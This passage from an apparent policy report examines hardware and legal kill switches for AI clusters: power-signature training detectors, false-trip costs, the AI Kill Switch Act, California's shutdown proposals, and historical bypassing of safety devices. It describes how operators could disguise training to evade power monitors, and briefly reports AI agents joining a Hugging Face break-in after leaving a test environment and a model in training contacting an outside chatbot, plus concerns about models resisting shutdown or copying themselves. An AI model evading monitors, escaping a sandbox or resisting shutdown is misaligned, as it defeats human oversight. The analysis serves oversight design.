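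A meter for a whole site records much less detail. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm that appears when thousands of accelerators alternate, about once a second, between computing and exchanging results. Their program follows this rhythm as it speeds up or slows down, using only two meter readings a second. They tested it on simulated power data.

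| Measurement | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| GPU's own readings, nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy in separating training from other work | About 43% detected |
| Coil on one H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Site meter, simulated | At least 96% detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes and 87% within a day |

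Disguising the training makes it slower or more expensive. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart gave a 20 percent cost increase as an example of what an operator might pay to disguise a chip's level of activity. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. The best disguise against the site meter is to vary the amount of work in each step. This does not slow the chips, but in a small test the model needed 93 percent more training to learn as much.

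These results are good evidence that power use can reveal training, at least on a single GPU. Nobody has yet shown this on a real cluster of thousands of GPUs. The site-meter method detects only a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it.

None of these monitors is passive, because each needs power, sensors and a computer to analyse the readings, although inspectors could keep their own computer separate from the cluster's software. The simplest passive alternative would be a limit on current, such as a fuse. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training peaks within about 3 percent of a processor's maximum rated power, while inference stays about 21 percent below it. A fuse is too imprecise to separate the two reliably, and an operator could get around it by lowering the chips' power limit until training drew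 no more power than inference.

Engineers could also tune a metal reed or an electrical circuit to respond to one rhythm. The simulation suggests this would work badly. A test for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59 percent of runs whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.1 hertz. An operator could vary the work in each step to hide 88 percent of five-minute periods from such tests without slowing the chips.

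The larger problem is that even a perfect training detector would stop both the weather model and the hacking agent, since both are in training. It would also probably have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents involved were not being trained at the time.

### Comparing power with approved work

If people first decide which work is acceptable, a monitor only has to detect departures from that work, without recognising whether they are dangerous. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could review an operator's code during approved work and record the chips' power use. Later, without access to the code, they could look for power patterns that did not match the recordings.

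In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on one H200 with a small language model. The approved work was inference and idle periods. The monitor learned only from recordings of that work and raised an alarm when at least three of five consecutive five-second windows looked unusual. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of approved work.

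This is a strong reply to the objection as long as the approved list contains no training runs. If the list allows training weather models, an operator could declare the weather model and instead train the hacking agent with the same design. The monitor would then have to distinguish one training run from another, which Kimpson did not test.

The monitor also depends on what the inspectors record. If they forget to record some approved work, it may raise constant alarms, which at least reveal the mistake. A dishonest operator can cause a less noticeable failure by running some training while the inspectors set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows of ordinary training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and raised no alarms on approved work. It still detected ordinary training, so a simple test with a known training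 run would not have exposed the fault.

### Voting between devices

Any device can trip by mistake. Suppose each one has a 1 percent chance of a false trip in a given month. To reduce the risk, an operator could put three devices on each rack and wire them so that the power goes off only if at least two trip. If *p* is the chance of a false trip for one device and the devices fail independently, the chance for the group is

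3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers the three ways exactly two devices can trip, and the second covers all three tripping. For *p* = 0.01, the result is 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent. The same formula applies to missed trips. If each device had a 5 percent chance of failing to trip when it should, the group would fail to trip about 0.7 percent of the time.

The calculation fails if one cause affects several devices. A hot afternoon might trip all three, or they might come from the same faulty batch. If *c* is the share of false trips that come from such a shared cause, the chance for the group is roughly

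cp + 3[(1 − c)p]²

With *c* at 10 percent, the result is 0.12 percent, four times the earlier figure. If every false trip has a shared cause, the chance returns to 1 percent, so the extra devices don't reduce it. Using different types of device helps unless one engineer gives them all the same wrong set point.

Repeated readings from a single meter have the same weakness. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, runs using the best disguise escaped detection in 73 percent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, which contains 288 such periods, 13 percent of these runs escaped entirely, because a run that was hard to detect in one period tended to be hard to detect in the next. If the periods had been independent, the monitor would almost certainly have caught every run.

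### Why most trips could be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare enough. Rahman and Tajdari's method detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work when tested on ordinary work. Suppose inspectors use it to check 100,000 jobs declared as something other than training, and 100 of them are really training. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 99 jobs and wrongly flag about 3,057.

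| Actual work | Jobs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden training | 100 | 99 |
| Other work | 99,900 | 3,057 |

Only 99 of the 3,156 alarms, about 3 percent, would be correct. If each alarm cut the power automatically, about 97 percent of the shutdowns would be mistaken. Requiring a second test with the same error rates would raise the correct share to about half, if the two tests' errors were independent.

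More chips mean more false alarms. Kimpson's single false alarm in 8.8 hours is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if each of Meta's 83,000 GPUs had false alarms at that rate, there would be about 9,400 an hour.

Even a tripwire that detected training perfectly would stop safe runs along with dangerous ones. If one training run in a thousand were dangerous, it would stop 999 safe runs for every dangerous one. A power-based trip makes more sense where almost any activity is suspicious, such as at a site that has agreed to shut down. Elsewhere, a human check before the power goes off would avoid many false stops, but the safeguard would then depend on someone responding in time.

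### What one false stop costs

The cost of a false stop depends on the size of the cluster and the time it loses:

cost = accelerators × hourly price × (hours off + hours to restart + hours of work lost)

This example assumes a cluster of 100,000 NVIDIA B200 GPUs, each rented at $5.50 an hour. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian article citing the data company Silicon Data, gives a rental price of about $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in August 2026. Immediate access can cost much more. The cloud company Nebius announced a rate of $8.50 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

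The work lost in a shutdown depends on how long ago the last checkpoint was saved. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites a common interval of 100 training steps at about 20 seconds each, or about 33 minutes, so a stop at a random moment loses about 17 minutes of work on average. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by engineers at Meta, reports that restarting takes up to 10 minutes at that scale. Restarting after a power cut would probably take longer, because every server would have to start up again.

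Those 27 minutes cost about $240,000. If staff also need four hours to investigate and reset the device, the total rises to about $2.4 million, or $3.8 million at Nebius's price. Most of the cost comes from the investigation, which also keeps software from restarting a dangerous run.

With 72 GPUs per rack, the cluster has about 1,390 racks. The table assumes that a false trip in any rack stops the whole run for the same length of time. It uses the monthly probabilities from the voting example and counts only shared causes within a rack.

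| Devices on each rack | False stops per year | Cost per year | Share of the cluster's yearly rental value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | About 167 | $407 million | 8.5% |
| Three with voting, 10% of false trips from shared causes | About 21 | $51 million | 1% |
| Three with voting, fully independent | About 5 | $12 million | 0.25% |

Voting makes a large difference, but these figures depend heavily on the assumed false-trip rate of 1 percent. If each device tripped falsely once every thousand months, even the single-device arrangement would cost only about $41 million a year.

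Training runs already stop often for other reasons. Meta's Llama 3 run in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). More recently, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server had eight GPUs, that was about one interruption every two and a half hours on twice as many GPUs. Only three of the 678 interruptions they list came from cooling or thermal parts. Despite the interruptions, the job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training.

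Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each recovery took 10 minutes, the cluster would spend only 44 percent of its time training. Five false trips a year would add little disruption to the roughly 80 failures a day if the run restarted automatically. But if each trip required a four-hour investigation, it would be far more disruptive than an ordinary failure.

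To reduce the delays, the Meta engineers divide the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, with a copy of the model in each group. When one GPU fails, only its group stops. They report that this raises useful training time from 44 to 80 percent. A false trip in one rack would then disrupt training much less than in the example, but a correct trip would no longer stop the run. Stopping it would require a trip in every group, or a switch that cuts the power to all of them.

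## Laws and bills that would require a shutdown capability

A switch that cuts power to a whole cluster helps only if somebody has the authority to use it and knows it works. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom took up both problems in 2026, though their work is still mostly bills and recommendations. The most detailed US federal bill would require AI companies to be able to stop their models, but it does not mention a fuse, a breaker or any other physical device.

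### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, who introduced it on 23 July. Lieu's office has published a text dated 13 July. Under that text, the bill covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It runs an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices.
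- It offers that system to others, for example through a website.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year.

At the August rental price of about $5.50 an hour for a B200 GPU, $100 million buys about 18 million GPU-hours. A cluster of 100,000 of these GPUs would use that in under eight days, so a leading developer could easily meet the first condition. Cheaper computing would let larger training runs stay below the limit, but the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of that department, would make the detailed decisions, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

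The bill would require a covered company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It does not define "shut down" or mention stopping a training run. Unless CISA's rules required more, a company could probably comply with software commands alone.

CISA would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing inference, reducing the computing power available to a system, or moving dependent work to an earlier version of the system. These steps would suit a widely used model, since shutting it down completely could disrupt critical infrastructure.

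In an emergency, the procedure would be:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, then decides whether there has been a covered incident.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which may be a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order, warns users as far as it can, preserves the model's weights and operating records, and confirms that it has complied.
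4. The department verifies this through an audit, data from the system, an on-site inspection or another forensic method.

The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A company that had to preserve the weights could not use a device that destroyed the model. An ordinary power cut would leave the model intact, but it can erase recent records still in working memory. If there were time, the company would do better to save those records before cutting the power.

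The maximum daily penalty would be $2 million for lacking the required capability and $20 million for disobeying an order. Renting 100,000 B200s would cost about $13.2 million a day at August prices, so only the higher penalty exceeds the value of keeping such a cluster running.

Testing is the weakest part of the bill. The department must check that a company has obeyed an order, but the bill requires no drill beforehand. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Without stricter rules, a company might not learn that its shutdown doesn't work until an emergency.

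### How the bill would apply to the 2026 incidents

A covered incident is any of the following: interference with a lawful instruction to shut down; unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage; a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor; or a loss of control. Loss of control includes a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, so the government could act before any deaths or heavy losses.

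However, the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the company could argue that the break-in was not a covered incident. The government could reply that red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and it is uncertain which argument would succeed.

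The text is dated before OpenAI learned what its agents had done, which may explain the gap. Congress could close it by exempting only events that stay inside the test environment.

The 20 September incident is also difficult because the model that contacted an outside chatbot was still in training, and the bill's duties apply to systems that a company already offers to others and earns money from. On a strict reading, the bill would have required OpenAI to be able to shut down its public models but not the one in training.

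Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In mid-November, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* still described a lack of federal AI rules. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

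### California's order and recommendations

In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under the bill, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a full shutdown before it began training a model. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down the machines a customer was using. According to a California State Assembly document, the developer's duty applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that the developer controlled. Copies that other people had downloaded would not have needed a kill switch.

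On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed an executive order that returned to the idea. The order did not itself require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. Newsom said a kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to", according to The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*.

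The order was more specific about testing than the federal bill was. According to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the experts were to consider how an independent organisation could keep verifying that a kill switch worked. They were also to consider adding loss-of-control events like the Hugging Face attack to the incidents that companies must report.

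The California governor's office summarised the resulting report's two main proposals on shutdown in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down.

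Unlike the federal bill, the proposed California procedures explicitly include stopping training. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, lists halting training runs, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access, all in coordination with cloud providers. Independent bodies would test these steps regularly and check that a model could not resist the shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. None of the published summaries mentions requiring a physical device.

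The company would be responsible for acting first, and the state would step in if the company could not or would not act. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, though a developer could ask a court to suspend it. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate.

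The reliability of the testing would depend on the testers' independence. CalMatters quotes a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. The report suggests that officials might assign auditors themselves, and that the state should be able to revoke an auditor's licence.

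These recommendations have no legal force. In late November, Newsom called on lawmakers to pass his administration's draft legislation within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). CalMatters reported in *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) that by 2 December four lawmakers had drafted bills and Newsom was planning another order so that agencies could prepare for laws that had not yet passed. A new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he wants "real shutdown authority" in the law, so the proposal may well outlast Newsom's term.

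### Other proposals in Washington and London

A second federal proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, has versions in both chambers of Congress. Supporters tried to move it through the Senate in September, but opponents blocked them. Semafor describes another Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz has said it addresses catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, so it may not require a way to shut down a cluster.

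In the United Kingdom, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an AI shutdown amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the government rejected the amendment. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, issued guidance in August 2026, but such guidance creates no legal duty by itself.

### Whether a kill switch is feasible

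Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, says shutting down one building can be trivially easy. Critics answer that models run across many sites and that a sudden stop harms the services that depend on them. Both claims can be true, because a cluster training one model is much easier to stop than a model the public already uses.

Cutting power to part of a training cluster usually stalls the whole run. But a company that has released a model runs many separate copies, and each can keep answering users after others stop.

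| Objection | Training cluster in one place | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs at many sites | Applies only if the company links several sites for one run | Applies: someone must find and stop every copy |
| A sudden stop harms dependent services | Mostly does not apply, unless other services share the building or its accelerators | Applies: users may need a backup or an earlier version first |
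| Copies survive elsewhere | Applies if a checkpoint has left the site | Applies, and there is no recall if the public can download the weights |
| A sudden drop in demand disturbs the grid | Applies strongly, because the load is in one place | Applies less if the load is spread over several regions |

Vermeer's claim still depends on somebody opening the right switches. Disconnecting a site from the grid may only start its generators, and Meta's 150-megawatt site has sixty main switchboards. But an operator can solve these practical problems in advance with drawings, labels and trained staff.

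The critics' argument is stronger for deployed models. Al Bayan reports that California's experts themselves acknowledge that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable, and that they regard a complete shutdown as a last resort. If the developer still hosts the model, ending users' access through software is probably faster than cutting power, and it doesn't interrupt unrelated services in the same buildings. Cutting power makes more sense there as a backup in case that software stops responding to commands.

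### Requiring a capability or a device

A law can require a result (a capability rule) or a piece of equipment (a device rule). A capability rule might require a company to stop all training within ten minutes of an order, by whatever means it chooses. A device rule might require every switchboard downstream of the backup batteries to have a breaker that can be opened by hand, with an undervoltage release that opens it automatically if its control circuit loses power.

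A rule that requires a shutdown capability can cover deployed models and new kinds of hardware without amendment, but a company may satisfy it with software that fails along with the rest of the system. A rule that requires a specific device, such as a breaker, avoids that problem, but a company could install the device at one site and run the model at another. Lawmakers could combine the two by requiring that companies be able to stop a model within a set time and have at least one way of doing so that uses none of the cluster's software. Texas's SB 6 takes a similar approach to power shortages by requiring a procedure for reducing a site's demand and any equipment the procedure needs.

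The two kinds of rule also give an inspector different things to check.

| Inspector's task | Capability rule | Device rule |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | The procedure, who may give the command, and who is on duty at night | The breaker's rating and wiring, its seals, and any sign of a bypass |
| Test | Give an unannounced order and time how long power use takes to fall | Open the breaker and confirm that backup power is off too |
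| Simulate a fault | Repeat the test with the management network disconnected | Cut power to the control circuit and see whether the breaker opens |
| Prevent a restart | Look for software that would relaunch the run | Padlock the breaker and try to close it remotely |
| What the check can miss | Undisclosed copies, or a model that would resist a real order | The same run continuing elsewhere |

A successful drill is limited evidence, especially if drills are rare. Suppose a shutdown has passed *n* drills in a row, and an inspector wants to know how unreliable it could still be. The usual 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is

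1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After twelve monthly drills without a failure, the limit is still 22 percent, and after 52 weekly drills it is about 6 percent. The calculation also assumes that nothing changes between drills, which is unrealistic for software. An inspector would need to repeat the test after every major update, whereas a sealed breaker changes only through wear, corrosion or somebody working on it.

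Drills are fairly cheap if the operator schedules them just after saving a checkpoint. If each one took 100,000 B200s out of use for an hour, it would cost about $550,000. Twelve a year would cost $6.6 million, or about 0.14 percent of the cluster's yearly rental value, not counting any parts that failed when the power came back. Unannounced drills would cost more because the cluster would also lose any work done since the last checkpoint. Cutting the whole load at once would require the grid operator's consent, so an inspector might test one hall at a time.

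Testing hall by hall does not show how likely the entire site is to stop. If each of the sixty main switchboards at Meta's site had an independent 1 percent chance of failing to open, the chance of all sixty opening would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent. One switchboard that stayed closed would matter little for a training run spread across the site, but it could matter a great deal for a deployed model, since the accelerators on that switchboard might be enough to keep several copies running.

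## Whether such safeguards can withstand pressure to run hardware hot

A breaker that passes an inspection in January protects nobody in June if staff have rewired it in the meantime. Operators of AI clusters have a particular reason to tamper with thermal and current trips, because hardware that runs close to its limits does more work for the money. The pessimistic argument has four steps:

1. Running chips, cooling and power supplies closer to their limits saves money.
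2. The closer they run to a set point, the more often the hardware throttles or trips when there is no danger.
3. The operator controls the set point.
4. The operator will therefore raise the set point or bypass the device.

The argument applies only to devices that respond to heat or current. A dead-man timer does not trip more often in a hot hall, though staff may want to defeat it for other reasons.

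### Where the money is

NVIDIA's A100 GPU (2020) drew up to 400 watts and its H100 (2022) up to 700. Each GPU at Meta's 150-megawatt site can draw 1,200 watts. Coolant is getting warmer too. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (2026), the company's Rubin servers can take in coolant at up to 45°C, which leaves the chips at about 55°C. In many climates, outdoor air can cool liquid that warm without refrigeration.

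NVIDIA cites an industry estimate that cooling energy costs fall by about 4 percent for each degree that an operator raises the chiller plant's temperature. It also claims that a 50-megawatt site can save more than $4 million a year in energy and water by moving to liquid cooling. That is only about 0.3 percent of what the site's GPUs would rent for. If it used as much power per GPU as Meta's site, it could run about 27,700 GPUs, which would rent for about $1.3 billion a year at $5.50 an hour each.

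The larger gain comes from freeing power for computing, since an operator often cannot enlarge its power supply for years. Meta's planners set aside 300 of each switchboard's 3,000 kilowatts for cooling and leave 2,700 for computing. If warmer coolant halved the cooling load, the spare 150 kilowatts could run 5.6 percent more accelerators. On a 50-megawatt site, that would add about $74 million a year in rental value, before subtracting the cost of buying the accelerators.

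Operators can also oversubscribe the supply, which means connecting more equipment than it could carry if everything peaked at once. A 2,700-kilowatt supply can carry 22 racks that each peak at 120 kilowatts, but an operator could connect 27 if they average only 100 kilowatts. Because the racks in a training run tend to peak together, oversubscribing requires software that lowers the accelerators' power limits in time to prevent an overload. Oversubscribing also keeps the current closer to the level at which a breaker trips.

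Running hardware near its limits therefore saves money, and the pressure is probably stronger on electrical current limits than on temperature limits.

### Warmer coolant and hotter chips

Coolant can get warmer without the chip getting hotter. In steady operation:

chip temperature = coolant temperature + power × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance is how many degrees hotter than the coolant a chip runs for each watt of heat it gives off. With coolant at 30°C and a resistance of 0.04°C per watt, a 1,000-watt chip runs at 70°C. If the coolant warms to 45°C and nothing else changes, the chip reaches 85°C. A better cold plate, with a resistance of 0.025°C per watt, would bring it back to 70°C.

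NVIDIA says that its cold plates keep the chips "within validated operating limits" with coolant at 45°C and that performance does not suffer. The chips could still run hotter than before, since a chip can warm by ten degrees and remain within its limits.

If the chip does run 10°C hotter, a 40°C margin below its trip temperature shrinks to 30°C. After a complete loss of coolant, the 1,000-watt chip on half a kilogram of copper would reach the trip temperature in about 5.8 seconds instead of 7.7. John Holba of Honeywell makes the same point about whole cooling systems in *Why AI infrastructure is forcing a rethink of thermal resiliency*. He warns that warmer supply temperatures leave "significantly less tolerance for disruption", so a sudden rise in load can cause throttling or protective shutdowns before pumps and valves respond. Honeywell has a commercial interest in the subject, but the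 physics supports his warning.

Hotter chips also leak more power, which offsets some of the savings from warm coolant. If leakage accounts for 150 watts of a 1,000-watt chip and doubles every 25°C, a rise of 10°C adds about 48 watts. Across 2,700 kilowatts of chips, that is about 130 kilowatts, nearly all of the 150 kilowatts the operator saved by halving the cooling load. Most operators therefore do best with warm coolant and fairly cool chips, which leaves more room below the trip point than one would expect from the phrase "running hot".

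### What heat does to the chip's life

Operators own or rent very expensive chips, and heat speeds up several of the processes that wear them out. Engineers often estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation, which comes from chemistry:

ratio of wear rates = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ and T₂ are the cooler and hotter temperatures in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how sensitive a process is to heat. With E at 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption, warming a chip from 70°C to 80°C makes it wear almost twice as fast. With E at 0.3, it wears only about a third faster.

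In 2012, Nosayba El-Sayed, Bianca Schroeder and colleagues at the University of Toronto studied failures at several large data centres. They found that temperature harmed disks less than the standard models predicted, and saw little sign that it caused memory errors or server outages. GPUs may be more sensitive to heat. A later study of Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 GPUs, found that the GPUs' reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling removed their heat. Neither study covered today's liquid-cooled accelerators.

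An operator might run hardware hot even if doing so doubled the failure rate. Suppose that 2 percent of a cluster's 100,000 GPUs fail each year from heat-related causes, that each costs $40,000 to replace, and that running hotter raises that rate to 4 percent. The extra 2,000 failures cost $80 million. The cluster's yearly rental value is about $4.8 billion, so the operator would make money overall if running hotter produced more than 1.7 percent extra computing. Operators also tend to replace accelerators when better ones arrive. If they retire a chip after five years, they lose nothing when heat cuts its life from 20 years to 10.

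The desire to protect chips gives operators a strong reason to keep a thermal trip that prevents immediate destruction, but a much weaker reason to accept one set well below the temperature that would destroy the chips.

### A few degrees can multiply false trips

Take a cluster with 1,390 racks, each with a thermal trip. Suppose that each rack's highest temperature of the day averages 80°C and varies from day to day in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3°C. If throttling does not intervene, the number of false trips depends on the set point like this:

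| Set point | False trips in the whole cluster |
|---|---|
| 95°C | One in about seven years |
| 92°C | About 16 a year |
| 89°C | About 685 a year |
| 86°C | About 11,500 a year |

Lowering the set point from 92°C to 89°C produces over 40 times as many false trips. Running the cluster 3°C hotter with the set point at 92°C has the same effect. A device that caused little trouble when an inspector approved it could therefore become intolerable after the operator raised the coolant temperature, even though nobody had touched it.

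Real temperatures do not follow a bell curve exactly, and throttling would prevent many of these trips, though it would also slow training. But the steepness of the relationship is realistic and is good evidence for the second step of the pessimistic argument.

An operator who wanted to raise a thermal set point would also have a reasonable technical argument. Temperature is a very poor indicator of whether a model is dangerous, so raising the set point from 89°C to 92°C would barely reduce protection against dangerous models and would prevent hundreds of interruptions a year.

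### Who controls the set point

The third step is only partly true. An operator chooses the fuses and breakers and can replace or adjust them, but the manufacturer normally sets the temperature at which a chip shuts itself down. A manufacturer that pays for failed chips under warranty doesn't want customers to raise that limit, and customers gain little by trying because they risk destroying their own equipment.

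Defeating a device in every tray would also take much more work than changing a central firmware setting, which could be done in moments. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with four in each tray has 25,000 trays. At 12 minutes per tray, fitting a bypass wire to each would take 5,000 hours, or about a month for 30 technicians. It could still be done, but management would have to approve it, and an inspector could find the wires. Changing the firmware setting would leave much less evidence.

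### Steamboat safety valves

Whether operators will defeat a safeguard they dislike is a question about people, and older industries have tested it. A typical safety valve on a nineteenth-century boiler had a weight on a lever that held the valve closed until steam pressure lifted it. Ignoring the weight of the lever itself:

opening pressure = weight × leverage ÷ valve area

A steamboat's safety valve with an area of ten square inches, held shut by a 110-pound weight on a lever with a leverage of ten, opens at 110 pounds per square inch. Hanging another 50 pounds at the same point on the lever would raise that to 160, so the boiler could deliver more power and the boat could go faster.

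Contemporaries accused steamboat crews of weighting safety valves or tying them down, especially during races. Others thought newspapers had exaggerated racing's role in explosions, so it is uncertain how common the practice was. Congress took the practice seriously. Its 1838 law had proved weak, and the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven boiler explosions that killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a stronger one.

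The U.S. Congress's steamboat safety act of 1852 dealt with defeated valves in several ways:

- Inspectors could have one safety valve "taken wholly from the control of all persons engaged in navigating such vessel". The boat's certificate had to state how they had secured it against interference.
- Inspectors had to test each boiler with water pressure every year. They tested the strongest type of standard boiler at 165 pounds per square inch but allowed it to work at no more than 110.
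- They also had to examine boats as they came and went, so that a crew could not prepare for one annual visit and then do as it liked.
- Anyone who intentionally loaded or obstructed a valve, "whether acting under orders or not", had to forfeit $200 and could go to prison for up to 18 months.
- Engineers, pilots and mates had to point out defects to the inspectors. Engineers and pilots who failed to do so would lose their licences.

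Inspectors could lock one valve while the crew kept control of another, so the engineer could still release steam in ordinary work but could not raise the pressure at which the locked valve opened.

The law seems to have worked, though perhaps less well than its supporters believed. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and traffic, finds that explosions at first fell dramatically after 1852. It also finds that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and that the government's research may have helped more than its rules.

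Inspectors also varied in quality. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer complained that politicians had replaced good supervising inspectors with men who could not stop a steamer's engines "to save their lives". *Steamboat Inspectors*, in the same magazine, accused one district's inspectors of enforcing the new law too loosely. The temptation to overload valves probably outlasted the first laws, since Britain's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1894* still set a fine of up to £100 for adding weight to a passenger steamer's valve beyond the surveyor's limit.

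### The Evans safety guard

A less encouraging case from the same period is a self-acting device that Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, perfected in 1850. It used an easily melted alloy to warn the engineer of dangerous heat in a boiler. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) explains that the US Treasury, which ran the inspection service, had put it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. Officials wanted it as insurance against incompetent or careless engineers.

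The engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and "humbug", and thought they took away control of their own machinery. Their resistance ended the guards' use by the early 1860s.

Pride was only part of the reason. Bernhardt says the guard apparently did not work well, and government chemists struggled to produce an accurate alloy. The case still matters to anyone who wants to put passive devices in clusters, because the guard did not last even though it had official backing and eminent scientific supporters and did not depend on the engineer's judgement. The engineers who worked beside it every day considered it unreliable and insulting.

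### Bypassed machine guards in Germany

The best figures on how often workers defeat safeguards come from German factories. Many machines have doors or covers with interlock switches that stop the machine when someone opens them, and workers can disable a switch by bridging it with a wire or inserting a spare key. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, studied this practice in metalworking firms on behalf of Germany's accident insurers.

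The team used two questionnaires. The general one asked 940 people, about 65 percent of them safety specialists or insurers' inspectors, to estimate how common bypassing was. On average, they thought that almost 37 percent of guards were out of action permanently or some of the time. Safety specialists employed by the firms estimated just under a third. The 37 percent figure is an average of opinions, though people often cite it as a count of guards.

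For the other questionnaire, inspectors visiting factories recorded details of 202 machines on which they had found a bypass or staff had told them about one. This sample cannot show how common bypassing is, and it probably includes too many bypasses that were easy to see. It is much better evidence of how and why people do it:

- A bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of them needed no special tool or key.
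- In almost 60 percent of cases the firm tolerated the bypass, and about 14 percent of operators said the firm expected it of them.
- In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service staff had shown how to do it, and in ten the tool for it had come with the machine.
- Over half the machines dated from 1995 or later, so old equipment was not the main problem.
- When workers bypassed a guard for a particular task, they left it that way for normal automatic operation in 69 percent of cases.

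Operators also considered bypassing safeguards much less dangerous than inspectors did, rating the danger at 2.53 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with the inspectors' 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues suggest that people who work at a bypassed machine for a long time without an accident come to see the bypass as harmless. This effect would be even stronger with an AI tripwire, because staff might see dozens of false trips and never a real one.

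The most common motive was work speed, with 43 percent of the reasons given in the general survey concerning saving time or raising output. But for about 30 to 40 percent of the machines on which workers had bypassed guards for automatic operation or setting up, there was no safe way to do the job with the guard working. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) likewise attributes most bypassing to poor design, which makes workers see the guard as harassment.

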